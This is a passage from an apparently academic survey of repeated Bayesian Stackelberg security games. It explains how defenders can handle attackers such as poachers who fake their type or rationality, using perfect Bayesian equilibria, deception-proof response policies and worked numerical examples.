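A perfect Bayesian equilibrium resolves this circularity. It consists of a strategy for the defender and one for each attacker type. After every history that occurs, each strategy is a best reply to the others, and the defender's belief follows from Bayes' rule. At least one such equilibrium exists here because both sides have finitely many actions.

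A two-round version of the A/B game is small enough to solve by hand. Type 1, the original attacker, gets 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. Type 2's payoffs are reversed. The two types are equally likely, and the defender gives each target a coverage of 1/2 in the first round.

A face-value defender treats every attack as honest. After an attack on A, it is certain that the attacker is type 1 and gives A a coverage of 3/4. After an attack on B, it gives A a coverage of only 1/4. A type 1 attacker that honestly attacks A gets 3/2 in the first round and 3/4 in the second. If it attacks B first, it gets only 1/2 in the first round but 9/4 in the second, when A is lightly guarded. Type 2 can gain in the same way by attacking A first, so both types always lie to this defender.

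If the defender expected both types to lie every time, it would infer the opposite type from each attack, and the attacker would do better by being honest. In equilibrium, each type therefore mixes honesty and lying, attacking A and B with equal probability in the first round. The attack reveals nothing about the type, so the defender's belief stays at 1/2. In the second round, each type attacks its true favourite. The defender thinks an attack on either target is equally likely, so it does equally well however it divides its coverage. It gives 2/3 to whichever target the attacker chose in the first round. Type 1 then gets 5/2 in total from either honesty (3/2 + 1) or lying (1/2 + 2), so it is willing to mix.

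| | Total for type 1 | Total for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker, face-value defender | 9/4 | −1 |
| Lying attacker, face-value defender | 11/4 | −5/4 |
| Both sides in equilibrium | 5/2 | −1 |

In this game, a defender that knows the attacker may be deceptive avoids the whole loss from deception, although the attacker keeps half of its gain. Oddly, in equilibrium the defender shifts its coverage after an attack even though it has learned nothing from it. If it didn't, lying would only hurt the attacker, so the attacker would go back to being honest, and the defender would then want to react to attacks.

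### Why only past attacks matter

The full history of the game includes the guards' past positions as well as the attacks. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which both sides ignore those positions. The positions give the defender no information about the attacker's type, because Bayes' rule updates the defender's beliefs using only the attack probabilities, and they don't affect later payoffs. If one side ignores them, the other gains nothing by using them.

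This makes the problem much smaller. With five targets, one guard and three rounds, the players need a plan for 31 possible histories if only attacks are counted, instead of 651. For each history, the defender also chooses only a coverage, which is one number per target, instead of a probability for every way of placing the guards.

The defender can therefore choose whatever coverage is best for the current round given its belief, without sacrificing anything to learn. Its coverage can't affect the current attack, because the attacker hasn't seen it, and it can't affect later rounds, because later play depends only on the attacks. Only the attacker has to weigh the current round against later ones. In the search methods described earlier, by contrast, the defender chooses coverages partly for the information they will bring.

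### How the program finds an equilibrium

The computation turns "best reply" into a set of equations. Let v(h) be the most that an attacker type can still get after history h. It must be at least as large as the value of attacking any target i, which is u(i | h) + v(h, i). It must exactly equal that value for every target the type attacks with positive probability, because otherwise the type would be wasting attacks on an inferior target. In one equation per target,

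y(i | h) × [v(h) − u(i | h) − v(h, i)] = 0

Either the attack probability or the shortfall in brackets is zero. The defender has similar conditions. It multiplies each target's attack probability by the difference a guard would make, Rᵢ − Pᵢ, and covers the targets with the largest products first.

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when all these conditions hold at every history. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues write each condition as a quantity that can't be negative and must be zero in equilibrium. They then use an optimisation solver to minimise δ, an upper bound on all of those quantities. Since an equilibrium exists, the minimum is zero, and the strategies the solver returns are an equilibrium if and only if δ has reached zero.

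The program is hard to solve because it is non-linear. Calculating the defender's belief involves multiplying attack probabilities from successive rounds, and the solver has to choose all of those probabilities at once. The problem is easier in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. For repeated zero-sum games in which one player knows the state of the game and the other knows only its probabilities, *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) gives a linear program for the informed player's strategy. Security games with several attacker types generally aren't zero-sum, because the attacker's payoffs vary with its type and the defender's don't.

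Bayes' rule cannot update the defender's belief after an attack that no type of attacker should ever make, because it gives zero divided by zero. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues deal with this by supposing that every type has the same tiny chance of attacking a target it would normally avoid. A single surprise then leaves the defender's belief unchanged, and the players solve the remaining rounds from there. According to the paper, this completes any equilibrium without changing the play that was expected to occur. That may not always hold, because the attacker may have avoided the surprise attack only for fear of the defender's response, and the recomputed response may be milder.

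### When attackers lie

The experiments used random games with rewards between 1 and 10 and penalties between −10 and −1. The first set had two attacker types, 4 to 12 targets, and two or three rounds. The researchers measured how often a type-1 attacker chose a target that was not its best one in the current round, and averaged each data point over 220 games.

Attackers lied most often when the defender's prior about the attacker's type was in the middle of its range. A defender that starts out nearly certain of the type hardly changes its belief after one misleading attack. Lying also became more common as the number of targets grew. The researchers suggest that extra targets give attackers more ways to deceive and more to gain from it. In two-round games, attackers lied less as the number of guards grew. With a guard for every target, the defender would leave nothing exposed, whatever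 it believed.

Adding a third round made attackers lie somewhat more often in the first, because they had two later rounds in which to benefit. The peak in lying also moved towards higher priors on the attacker's true type, because an attacker who can repeat a lie has a better chance of overturning a belief that is already close to the truth. Attackers who lied in the first round also lied in the second at a roughly proportional rate. Those who were honest in the first round sometimes lied in the second if the prior on their true type was low, but hardly ever if it was high. Successive lies were therefore linked, and a defender who treated them as independent would have updated too fast.

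Similarly, with three types and eight targets, the frequency of lying rose and then fell as the prior on the attacker's own type increased. The split of the remaining probability between the other two types mattered less.

### How much the aware defender saves

The main experiment compares three situations in three-round games with five targets and two types, again averaged over 220 games. In the first, the attacker is honest and the defender takes its attacks at face value. In the second, the defender still takes attacks at face value, but the attacker deceives as profitably as possible. In the third, both sides play the equilibrium. The defender applies Bayes' rule in all three, so the comparison isolates the effect of the attack probabilities the defender puts into the rule.

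When the defender took attacks at face value, deception gave the attacker a significant gain and the defender a significant loss. Both were drastically smaller when the defender allowed for deception. The hand-solved game above has the same pattern, except that the defender there recovers the entire loss.

These results come from conditions that favour the aware defender. It has the right prior, knows the payoffs of every type on the list, and faces an attacker who plays the same equilibrium. The last condition may not hold, because a repeated game can have several equilibria, the program returns one of them, and the attacker has no way in the model to learn which one the defender has computed. The payoffs were also drawn independently for the two sides, so the experiment doesn't cover games that are close to zero-sum, where the attacker has less to gain from deception.

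An attacker can gain from deception even if its opponent doesn't use Bayes' rule. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study opponents who only count how often each action has occurred. They define a "deception bonus" as the difference in payoff between the best deceptive strategy and the best fixed mixture of actions. They also give exact methods for finding the best deceptive strategy when there are few actions or the opponent's memory is short.

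### Runtimes and longer games

The equilibrium program is practical only for very small games. With two rounds, its runtime stayed modest up to ten targets, but with three rounds it exceeded 24 minutes at five targets. Each extra round multiplies the number of attack histories by the number of targets, so a faster computer would make only slightly larger games practical. A park divided into hundreds of squares, with patrols planned over many seasons, is far too large for the program to handle.

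In *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran the same program on games with two targets and two types. The program was extremely accurate for up to six rounds but ran out of memory at seven. Their own method uses reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves a strategy by trial and error. Here the computer plays both sides of the game. The strategy takes the defender's current belief as its input instead of the full list of attacks, so the input stays the same size however long the game lasts. Training starts with the last round and works backwards, as in the calculation by hand. Because a small change in belief can call for a very different strategy, they train a separate strategy for each of many sample beliefs and interpolate between them.

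Chen and colleagues measure the error as the most that either side could gain by changing its strategy from any point in the game onwards. In ten-round games with two targets, the average error was just under 0.5, which they estimate is about 0.1% of the total utility. Ordinary self-play with a neural network that reads the whole history did much worse. In one set of ten-round zero-sum games, its average error was about 15, compared with 0.9 for the new method, when neither had access to the rules of the game. The new method's error roughly doubled with three attacker types. Chen and colleagues prove convergence only for zero-sum games, though the errors in other games were similar.

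Another of their experiments shows an effective disguise. A player who is either an ally or an enemy crosses a grid, with each type heading for a different corner, while a second player decides whether to tag it. Tagging an enemy earns 10 points and tagging an ally loses 20, so a tag is worthwhile only if the probability of an enemy is above 2/3. In one starting position, the trained enemy moved straight up 93% of the time and the trained ally 84% of the time. If both types are equally likely beforehand, an upward move raises the probability of an enemy only to about 0.53. The enemy therefore makes progress towards its corner without looking suspicious enough to tag. Simpler training produced an enemy whose first move revealed its type, and it did far worse against an opponent trained to exploit it.

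The same trade-off exists in games that never end. Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi (2020), in *Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games*, compare it to the choice British intelligence faced in the Second World War, when it left some decoded messages unused so that Germany wouldn't realise its code was broken. They study zero-sum games in which the uninformed player doesn't even know its own payoffs. The defender in the previous section, by contrast, could infer a zero-sum attacker's payoffs from its own. When chance determines the private information, an optimal strategy for the informed player is to decide at the start how much to reveal, possibly at random, and then play as if it knew only what it had revealed.

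In their security games, the defender has information the attacker lacks. In one example, the defender hides two treasures among three locations and has a single guard. If the game is played once, the attacker gets 1/3 on average. If it is repeated indefinitely, the attacker gets about 0.38 per round. The guard's movements would gradually reveal where the treasures are, so the defender has to protect them less well to keep their locations secret. Similarly, an attacker with a secret preference can't keep acting on it without revealing it.

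### When the attacker sees the coverage first

The theory of repeated deception is less complete for Stackelberg games, which make up most of the security games in this literature. If the defender announces a coverage in every round, it can choose from infinitely many, and Nguyen, Wang and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium always exists. They suggest approximating one by restricting the defender to a finite grid of coverages.

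For the smallest case, with two targets, two attacker types and one guard, they prove that there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the attacker is honest in every round. The proof assumes that the defender doesn't randomise over which coverage to announce, and that both sides have strictly positive rewards and strictly negative penalties.

An attacker can be honest in equilibrium even though Gan and colleagues found that it can profit by lying to a defender who learns from its attacks. Their defender takes attacks at face value. In an equilibrium, honesty only has to be a best reply to the defender's equilibrium strategy, which may react to attacks much less, or not at all.

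In the two-type A/B game, for example, suppose the defender announces a coverage of 1/2 for each target in every round, regardless of earlier attacks. Attacks then don't affect later coverage, so each type attacks its favourite target. The first attack reveals the attacker's type, but the defender doesn't use this information. It keeps coverage equal because it expects that, if it announced anything else, the attacker would hit the less protected target.

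That expectation isn't very believable. If the defender gave A a coverage of 0.6, a type-1 attacker would get 1.2 from attacking A and only 0.6 from attacking B, so it would not carry out the threat. The definition of equilibrium permits the threat because the defender never announces that coverage. If the attacker instead had to be honest after every coverage the defender might announce, the defender in the two-round game with equally likely types would use the first round to tell the types apart and the second to exploit what it had learned. But at any coverage that separates the types, at least one of them would gain by lying. With equal coverage, for instance, type 1 would again get 11/4 by lying and 9/4 by being honest. At least one type would still gain by lying if the zeros for failed attacks were replaced with small gains and losses, as the theorem requires.

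Nguyen, Wang and colleagues think that, at least in this simple setting, the theorem gives some justification for earlier studies that assumed honest attackers. That support seems weak, because the defenders in those studies did act on what they learned, which is what gives attackers a reason to lie.

### Attackers who keep to one false type

Nguyen, Butler and Xu (2020), in *Tackling Imitative Attacker Deception in Repeated Bayesian Stackelberg Security Games*, make the Stackelberg version more manageable by limiting the attacker to imitative deception. The attacker then chooses only one type from the list to imitate, whereas in the 2019 model it must choose an attack probability for every target after every history.

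In this case, the attacker decides once which type to imitate and does not change. The defender can use further attacks to rule out types that no attacker in the game is imitating, but not to distinguish between attackers who would all behave as type 2. To judge which of those it faces, the defender has only its prior and its understanding of who would gain from the imitation.

The researchers first give an exact algorithm for the repeated game with an honest attacker, which they believe is the first, and then extend it into a counter-deception algorithm. Because exact computation is demanding, they add two heuristics that limit how many rounds ahead the defender looks and how many attack histories it considers. Looking only a few rounds ahead would presumably miss deception that benefits the attacker much later, such as a poacher staying away from a valuable area for several seasons. In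 their experiments, imitation caused the defender a significant loss, and the counter-deception algorithm substantially reduced both that loss and the attacker's gain. The model does not cover attackers who stop imitating partway through the game.

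## Can the defender commit to a rule that makes honesty the attacker's best choice?

A face-value defender makes lying easy, because the attacker can predict which coverage each false type will bring. The defender could instead commit in advance to a response policy, a rule that sets its response to each type it might learn, and choose that policy so that the attacker gains nothing by lying. Gan and colleagues work out the optimal policy for security games. They again treat learning as a single step in which the attacker reports a type, true or false, and then keeps acting as that type.

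### What a response policy specifies

For each type the attacker might report, the policy sets a coverage and a target. The target must be one of the reported type's best choices under that coverage, since otherwise an attacker of that type wouldn't attack it. The attacker knows the policy and reports whichever type leads to the best result under its true payoffs. Playing the learned SSE is one such response policy, though usually not the best one.

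The defender can discourage lying by influencing which target an indifferent attacker chooses. In the A/B game, the profitable lie was to pose as an attacker who values both targets at 1 (the "even type"). The defender then covered each target with probability 1/2, and the liar attacked A for a utility of 3/2. But a real even attacker would be indifferent between A and B at that coverage, so the defender can make B the better choice by covering it with probability 0.49 instead of 0.50. An even attacker now gets 0.51 from B and 0.50 from A, and so attacks B. Anyone posing as one has to do the same and gets only 0.51, compared with 3/4 from being honest. The reduction in coverage can be as small as the defender likes, so the model leaves it out and assumes that the defender can cover each target with probability 1/2 and still steer the attack to B.

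The cut to B's coverage has to depend on the attacker's report. Gan and colleagues introduce the idea with a defender who takes 1/100 off B's coverage whatever it learns. That removes the incentive to pose as the even type. But if the original attacker reports honestly, the defender covers A with 0.75 and B with 0.24, so the attacker slightly prefers B and the defender loses 0.76 per attack instead of 0.25. A reviewer of their paper noted that the trick seems to assume that A is the more valuable target, and that its success would depend on which types are possible.

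### How to compare policies

When the defender has no probabilities for the attacker types, it might judge a policy by its utility against the worst type. Gan and colleagues show that this measure hardly distinguishes between policies if the attacker might be zero-sum. Any coverage leaves some target at which the defender gets no more than its maximin utility ū, and an honest zero-sum attacker would attack such a target. No policy can therefore guarantee more than ū, and a face-value defender already guarantees that much.

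The measure does not capture the benefit of steering in the A/B game. The even type is zero-sum there and holds the defender to −1/2 under either policy. But against the original attacker, the defender who steers gets −1/4, while the face-value defender gets −1/2.

Gan and colleagues instead compare the defender's utility against each type with what it would have had if that type were honest. The efficiency of a policy is the lowest of these ratios:

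efficiency = min over types θ of (utility when θ makes its best report) / û(θ)

where û(θ) is the defender's SSE utility against an honest attacker of type θ. For the ratios to make sense, they first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. Efficiency then lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means that deception costs the defender nothing against any type.

In the A/B game, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs makes its utility equal to the coverage of the attacked target. Against the original attacker, the face-value defender gets 1/2 instead of 3/4, a ratio of 2/3. Against the even type, which has no reason to lie, the ratio is 1. Playing the learned SSE therefore has an efficiency of 2/3.

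Another reviewer called the measure somewhat ad hoc, and the shift is a weakness. If the defender's payoffs were raised by 2 instead of 1, the same policy in the same game would have an efficiency of 6/7. The shift can also change which policy ranks first, because it raises the ratios most for the types against which the defender does badly. However, efficiency has the advantage of not requiring probabilities for the types.

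### Finding the best policy

The algorithm needs a finite list of possible types. It checks whether any policy can reach an efficiency of at least ξ. The defender can then find the best efficiency by binary search over ξ.

It starts by computing the SSE against each type and sorting the types from the highest û to the lowest. It then handles the types in that order. For the current type, it works out a floor for the coverage of each target i:

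hᵢ = max{0, (ξû − Pᵢ) / (Rᵢ − Pᵢ), kᵢ}

The second term is the coverage that gives the defender a utility of ξû if the attacker attacks i. The third term, kᵢ, is the lowest coverage at which no type already handled would prefer attacking i to what the policy gives it for being honest.

Next, the algorithm finds the target t that the current type would most want to attack if every target's coverage equaled its floor. The policy steers this type to t. Each target's coverage is the lower of its floor and its coverage in the SSE against this type, so the defender never needs more guards than it has.

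After the last type, the algorithm calculates the efficiency of the whole policy. If it is at least ξ, the answer is yes. Gan and colleagues prove that if it is lower, no policy reaches ξ.

The run below uses the A/B game with ξ = 1 and two possible attacker types, the original (type 1) and the even type. Each pair shows the values for A and B.

| | Type 1 | Even type |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's SSE utility, û | 3/4 | 1/2 |
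| Coverage that gives the defender ξû | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Coverage that deters types already handled | none needed | 3/4, 1/4 |
| Floor, h | 3/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/2 |
| Target to steer to | A | B |
| Coverage played | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Type 1 comes first and gets its usual SSE. For the even type, the deterrence row requires coverage of at least 3/4 at A, because type 1 gets 3/4 by being honest and would get more from A at any lower coverage. B is then the more attractive target for an even attacker.

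Under the finished policy, type 1 gets 3/4 from being honest and 1/2 from posing as the even type. The even type gets 1/2 from being honest and 1/4 from posing as type 1. Both types are therefore honest, so the defender gets its full SSE utility against each, and the efficiency rises from 2/3 to 1.

### Why honest reporting is optimal

A type has no reason to pose as one later in the order, because the floor kᵢ rules that out directly. It also gains nothing by posing as an earlier type. Suppose the policy steers an earlier type to target s. When the algorithm reaches the later type, that type's floor at s is no higher than the coverage the earlier type faces there. This is because the defender demands less of the later type, which has a lower û, and all the types handled so far already prefer honesty to attacking s at that coverage. An honest later type could therefore attack s on terms at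 least as good as it would get by posing as the earlier type, and the algorithm gives it its favourite target.

The same reasoning explains why the algorithm can handle one type at a time without revisiting earlier ones. It gives each type the most attractive honest result that the floors allow, so that type has as little reason as possible to lie. Gan and colleagues start from any policy that reaches ξ, replace its results one by one with the algorithm's, and show that the efficiency never falls below ξ.

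### When honesty has to be bought

Inducing the attacker to be honest can reduce the defender's payoff. The defender can always get honest reports by playing the same coverage whatever the attacker reports, but then it gains nothing from them. Under the algorithm's policies, the defender also gives up some payoff in exchange for honesty in some games.

Suppose the list for the A/B game also includes type 2, which values A at 1 and B at 3. When the attacker reports the even type, the policy has to steer it to A or B. If the policy chooses A, A's coverage can be at most 1/2, because an even attacker would only attack A if A had no more coverage than B. Type 1 can then get at least 3/2 by posing as the even type. To make type 1 honest, the defender has to offer it 3/2 as well, which means covering A with no more than 1/2, so the defender gets the same utility as if type 1 had lied. If the policy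 chooses B, the same problem arises with type 2. The best efficiency is 2/3, no higher than for a face-value defender.

Gan, Xu and colleagues, who study response policies in general Stackelberg games, find that the defender can do better by randomising where it steers the attack. In the three-type game, the defender can steer the attack to A or B with equal probability whenever the attacker reports the even type. Type 1 then expects only 1 from that lie, the average of 3/2 and 1/2. The defender can make honesty pay type 1 the same amount by covering A with probability 2/3 when type 1 reports truthfully, and it can treat type 2 the same way. This raises the efficiency to 8/9, the highest possible in this game.

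A coverage already randomizes where the guards go, which determines which target the attacker wants to hit. The coin toss adds a second kind of randomness that makes it harder to plan a lie around one particular target. In an example by Gan, Xu and colleagues, one poacher wants only area 1, another wants only area 2, and a third is zero-sum. All three are equally likely, and the rangers get 1 for stopping a raid and −1 for missing one. Without the coin toss, the rangers can average at most 1/3. With it, neither specialist gains by posing as the zero-sum poacher, since it would have to raid the wrong area half the time. The rangers can then fully guard whichever area an honest specialist prefers, which raises their average to 2/3.

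### Can small changes in coverage really steer an attack?

The defender needs to be able to lower the coverage of one target without lowering that of its rivals. This is easy when it can assign each guard to any single target. (If the target already has no coverage, the defender has to raise the coverage of every rival instead, and may have no guards to spare.)

Many real guards follow schedules that cover several targets together. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that steering can then fail. In their example, one guard follows one of four schedules, which between them cover four targets. The defender gets −1/3 in the SSE if the attacker breaks a tie by choosing target 2. But any small change in the schedules makes some other target more attractive than target 2, and the best result the defender can induce near the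 SSE is −2/3. A quite different mixture of schedules would get the defender close to −1/2. The paper proposes a replacement for the SSE that relies only on attacks the defender can induce. The policy algorithm assumes that every coverage within the budget is available, so a defender with schedules of this kind, such as an air marshal service, could not use it unchanged.

The defender also has to decide how large a nudge to give the attacker. Gan, Xu and colleagues computed policies under which the attacker preferred the intended choice by a set margin, in random games with payoffs between −1 and 1. Margins of up to 0.001 did not measurably reduce the defender's utility. With a margin of 0.01, the defender kept 97% or 98% of its utility, and with a margin of 0.1 it kept between 61% and 67% in small games and 79% in larger ones.

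These results are reassuring if the attacker is perfectly rational, but a less careful attacker would barely respond to such small differences in coverage. By the quantal response formula, an even attacker with λ = 3 who faced coverage of (0.50, 0.49) would attack B only about 51% of the time. If the defender expects that much carelessness, a liar can attack A almost half the time without being detected. It would average about 1 per attack, which is again more than the 3/4 it gets from honesty.

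### When the defender has no list of types

One reviewer objected that assuming a publicly known list of attacker types is very restrictive. Gan and colleagues reply in the paper that some lists are natural, such as the kinds of animal product a poacher might want, and that a long list can approximate a continuous range. If the attacker can claim any payoffs, the best policy is much harder to find. Birmpas and colleagues call computing it "a very challenging problem" and leave it open.

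For these cases, Gan and colleagues propose a simpler policy. The defender plays the SSE coverage against the reported type but draws the target at random from that type's best choices. The probability of steering to target i is proportional to e^(φUᵢ), where Uᵢ is the defender's utility there. This is the quantal response formula with the defender's utility in place of the attacker's and φ in place of λ. When φ is high, the defender nearly always steers to the target it prefers, and when φ is near zero, it chooses almost uniformly among them. The defender can apply this rule to any report without knowing what else the attacker could have reported.

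An honest attacker doesn't care which of its best choices it gets, but a liar usually does, so randomising among those choices deters some lies, but not others. Suppose the defender has one guard for three targets that are equally bad to lose, and the attacker values two of them at 1 and the third at almost nothing. If the attacker is honest, the defender covers each of the two valued targets with probability 1/2, and the attacker gets 1/2. If it poses as zero-sum, pretending to value all three equally, the defender covers each with probability 1/3. The liar would then get 2/3 against a defender who takes its behaviour at face value. Under the randomised policy, it has to attack the third target a third of the time and gets about 0.44, which is less than the 1/2 it gets by being honest.

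In the A/B game, however, the liar still gets 1 on average, because even the less attractive target is worth something to it. It keeps lying, and the defender still loses 1/2 per attack.

The reviewers were also less convinced by this policy than by the exact one. One saw little value in it beyond its ability to handle infinite lists, and another asked why it used this form of randomness. Gan and colleagues could test the policy only on finite lists, because they don't know how to compute the attacker's best lie when the list is infinite.

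### How the policies performed in random games

Gan and colleagues also tested the response policies in their simulations with lists of 100 types. The standard setting had 50 targets and 10 guards, and they repeated the tests with 10 and 1,000 types in an appendix. On purely random lists, where ignoring deception does the defender little harm, the best policy did only slightly better than playing the learned SSE. With φ = 10, the randomised policy's efficiency differed clearly from those of the other policies, which were close together.

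The advantage became large once the list always included the zero-sum type, the addition that hurts a face-value defender most. The best policy's efficiency stayed very high, sometimes close to 1, and the randomised policy's efficiency was usually between that and the face-value defender's.

The best policy does better than the three-type A/B game might have suggested, probably because a zero-sum attacker is indifferent among all the targets the defender covers. In a game with 50 targets, the defender can usually steer that attacker to one that few other types want. The A/B game has only two targets, and neither was a harmless place to send the attack.

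Computing time is not an obstacle. With 5,000 types and 500 targets, the exact algorithm took about eight minutes and the randomised policy a fifth of a second, not counting the time to compute the SSEs. But these are average results for artificial games, and they assume that the real attacker is on the list. An attacker whose type is missing may profit from a lie that the policy does not deter. In the two-type version of the A/B game, for example, the policy steers the even attackers to B, which is what an unlisted type 2 would want.

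### Response policies in other Stackelberg games

The algorithm works because both sides' payoffs in a security game depend only on which target the attacker hits and how much coverage that target has, so one floor per target is enough to deter a lie. For Stackelberg games in general, Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy can reach a given efficiency is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases almost certainly doesn't exist.

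Gan, Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a leader with a different aim, who knows the probability of each type and wants the highest average utility. With K types, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/K of the best average unless P = NP, even if the follower has only three actions. In their proof, each type stands for a point in a network, and the leader earns something only from types that it persuades to make one particular report. It can't persuade two types whose points are linked. Finding the best policy therefore means finding the largest set of points with no links between them, which is hard even to approximate. A crude method does guarantee 1/K. The leader finds the best policy against each type alone, then keeps the most valuable of these policies.

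Requiring honesty doesn't make this problem easier if the leader has to name a single result for each report. But if the leader can randomise over results, as with the coin toss above, a computer can find the best honest policy quickly by solving a linear program. Requiring honesty avoids a search through which types would imitate which, and randomising means the leader doesn't have to pick a single action to induce for each report. However, the best honest policy may be worse for the leader than the best policy that tolerates some lies. The problem is also manageable when there are only a few types.

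The best honest policy never does worse than the best single strategy for all types, because playing that strategy whatever the attacker reports is itself an honest policy. It can do much better. In the earlier example of poachers and seasonal prices, the best single patrol averages 0, while honest reports would give the rangers 1/4. In the policy from Gan, Xu and colleagues, the rangers keep the patrols they would use against honest poachers, but steer the raid to area 2 when prices seem normal. A poacher who feigns normal prices in a high-price season then gets −1/3 (a half chance of 1/3 and a half chance of −1), compared with 0 for honesty. The rangers lose only 0.005 in normal seasons and average 0.2475 across all seasons.

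Their simulations of random games also show that results depend on the number and mix of types. With five types, all the response policies did significantly better than the best single strategy and came close to the leader's utility against honest followers. Policies that tolerated lies usually exceeded it. But a leader who believed every report often did nearly as well, since some lies in these games help the leader. As the number of types grew, the trusting leader's utility fell much faster than that of the best honest randomised policy. A clear gap also appeared when the researchers mixed two groups of types whose interests opposed the leader's to different degrees.

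### Does the attacker know the policy and believe it?

A response policy protects the defender by deterring lies, so it works only if the attacker knows about it. Suppose the attacker in the A/B game thinks the defender takes reports at face value. It poses as the even type, the policy steers it to B, and it gets about 1/2. The attacker does badly by lying, but the defender still loses about 1/2 per attack, as much as if it had taken the report at face value.

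Gan and colleagues assume that the defender announces the policy or that the attacker learns it through constant interaction. They confirm in their response to the NeurIPS reviewers that the attacker knows the randomised policy too. Learning a policy from experience is harder than learning a coverage, because the attacker would need to know what the defender does after reports the attacker has never made. A patient attacker might experiment, as in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), where a follower explores the payoffs of a less patient leader until it has found the best manipulation. But a defender who learns once and then keeps its coverage for years gives the attacker little chance to experiment, so an announcement seems more realistic.

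The attacker also has to believe the announcement, which is seldom a problem with an ordinary coverage. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in a broad class of security games, any Stackelberg strategy is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The defender could therefore reasonably play the same coverage even if the attacker couldn't observe it.

A response policy has no such support when the defender has to make a concession to get honest reports. In the three-type A/B game, type 1 reports honestly because the defender has promised to cover A with probability only 2/3. Once the defender has the report, it would do better to cover A with probability 3/4, and an attacker who expects this will lie. The two-type version doesn't have this problem, because the policy gives the defender its full SSE utility against both types, so it gains nothing by breaking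 its promise.

The same difficulty exists outside security. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) studies a firm that promises a level of output but can then secretly change it, so its rival doesn't believe the promise. The proposed remedy is for the firm to pay a deposit to a third party before the game. A park service has no obvious equivalent to this deposit, but one that deals with many poaching gangs over the years might keep its promises to protect its reputation.

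The policy also depends on the attacker continuing to act like the type it imitates. In the two-type A/B game, an attacker who poses as the even type and then hits A still gets 3/2, whichever target the defender tried to steer it to. *Learning to Lead* (2025) models such agents, who first choose the most useful false report and then the action that suits their true type.

Economists have a stricter standard of honesty for such agents, which goes back to Roger Myerson's work in 1982. An agent must prefer reporting honestly and following the recommended action to making any false report and then taking any action. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this standard to a wide class of problems that includes Stackelberg games. The paper shows that the best rule meeting the standard is usually quick to compute, even in games where the best policy against consistent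 imitators is not.

The defender can do much worse under the stricter standard. In the two-type A/B game, steering no longer deters type 1, so the defender has to deter it through coverage alone, and the best possible efficiency falls from 1 to 0.8. The defender can reach 0.8 by setting coverage to 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B whatever the attacker reports, so in this game it gains nothing from learning the attacker's type. Gan, Xu and colleagues leave attackers who stop pretending to future work, but they expect that a response policy could still guarantee the leader at least as much as the best single strategy.

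## What should the defender do when the attacker fakes its degree of rationality?

A response policy can also protect a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs and uses attacks only to estimate λ. The policy then sets a coverage for every λ the defender might learn. In the earlier game with one guard and two targets, the attacker profited by attacking at random, because a defender who took the attacks at face value learned that λ = 0, moved the guard to target 2 and got −9.5 instead of 10.

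If the defender commits to guarding target 1 whatever it learns, the attacker gets 1 from attacking target 1 and 0 from target 2. Attacking at random gives it only 1/2 on average, so it no longer gains by pretending to be random. The attacker does best by attacking target 1 every time, and the defender recovers its full utility of 10.

In other games too, the attacker gains nothing by choosing its targets badly if the coverage doesn't depend on λ. A defender who is sure that the attacker is really rational can therefore ignore its estimate of λ and play the SSE coverage, adjusted slightly to break ties. The two main papers on this problem assume that the attacker is rational, so they leave out the harm this policy does when the attacker really is careless.

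A policy that depends on λ can sometimes do even better. The defender may prefer an attacker who behaves less rationally, and it can reward the attacker for doing so.

### One coverage for each interval of λ

Nguyen and colleagues look for the best policy of this kind. Since λ can take any value from 0 to infinity, they divide the scale into intervals, and the defender plays the same coverage for every λ in an interval. The attacker knows the policy and imitates whichever λ gives it the highest utility. As in the earlier models of imitative deception, the defender learns once and the attacker keeps up the deception. In *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, Nguyen and Sinha point out that previous work on faked behaviour covers only one-shot games like this one.

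Within an interval, the attacker has an easy choice. The coverage stays the same, and under a fixed coverage the attacker's average utility rises with λ, because a higher λ moves attacks towards better targets. Nguyen and colleagues prove this by working out how fast the average changes as λ increases. The rate is

½ Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢqₖ(uᵢ − uₖ)²

which is the variance of the attacker's utility across its own attacks, and a variance can't be negative. The attacker therefore always imitates the highest λ in some interval. With 50 intervals, it has only 50 values to compare.

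The defender can calculate how well it would do if the attacker imitated each of the same values. Call the value being considered the intended λ. The attacker will choose it only if no other interval is more attractive, so the defender assigns to each other interval the coverage that hurts the attacker most. These coverages don't hurt the defender as long as the policy works, because the defender never has to use them.

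Let r be the most that the attacker could still get from any of the other intervals. For the intended interval, the defender then solves

maximise Σᵢ qᵢUᵢ, subject to Σᵢ qᵢuᵢ ≥ r

where the attack probabilities qᵢ are those for the intended λ. After repeating this for every interval, the defender keeps the policy that gives it the highest utility.

In the random-attack game, guarding target 1 hurts the attacker most at every λ and limits its utility to at most 1. The table shows the defender's best coverage for three intended values of λ.

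| Intended λ | Coverage of target 1 | Defender's utility | Attacker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The defender does best when the attacker imitates the highest λ, so the general method again gives the simple policy of guarding target 1 throughout.

### Computing the coverage for an intended λ

The maximisation is the slow part, and the local search described earlier can stop at a local maximum that isn't the best one. *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012) replaces that search with a binary search and a piecewise-linear approximation, which together can get as close as desired to the best coverage against a known λ. The US Coast Guard used the method in PROTECT, its system for planning patrols in the port of Boston. Nguyen and colleagues use the same two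 steps and add the condition that the attacker must get at least r.

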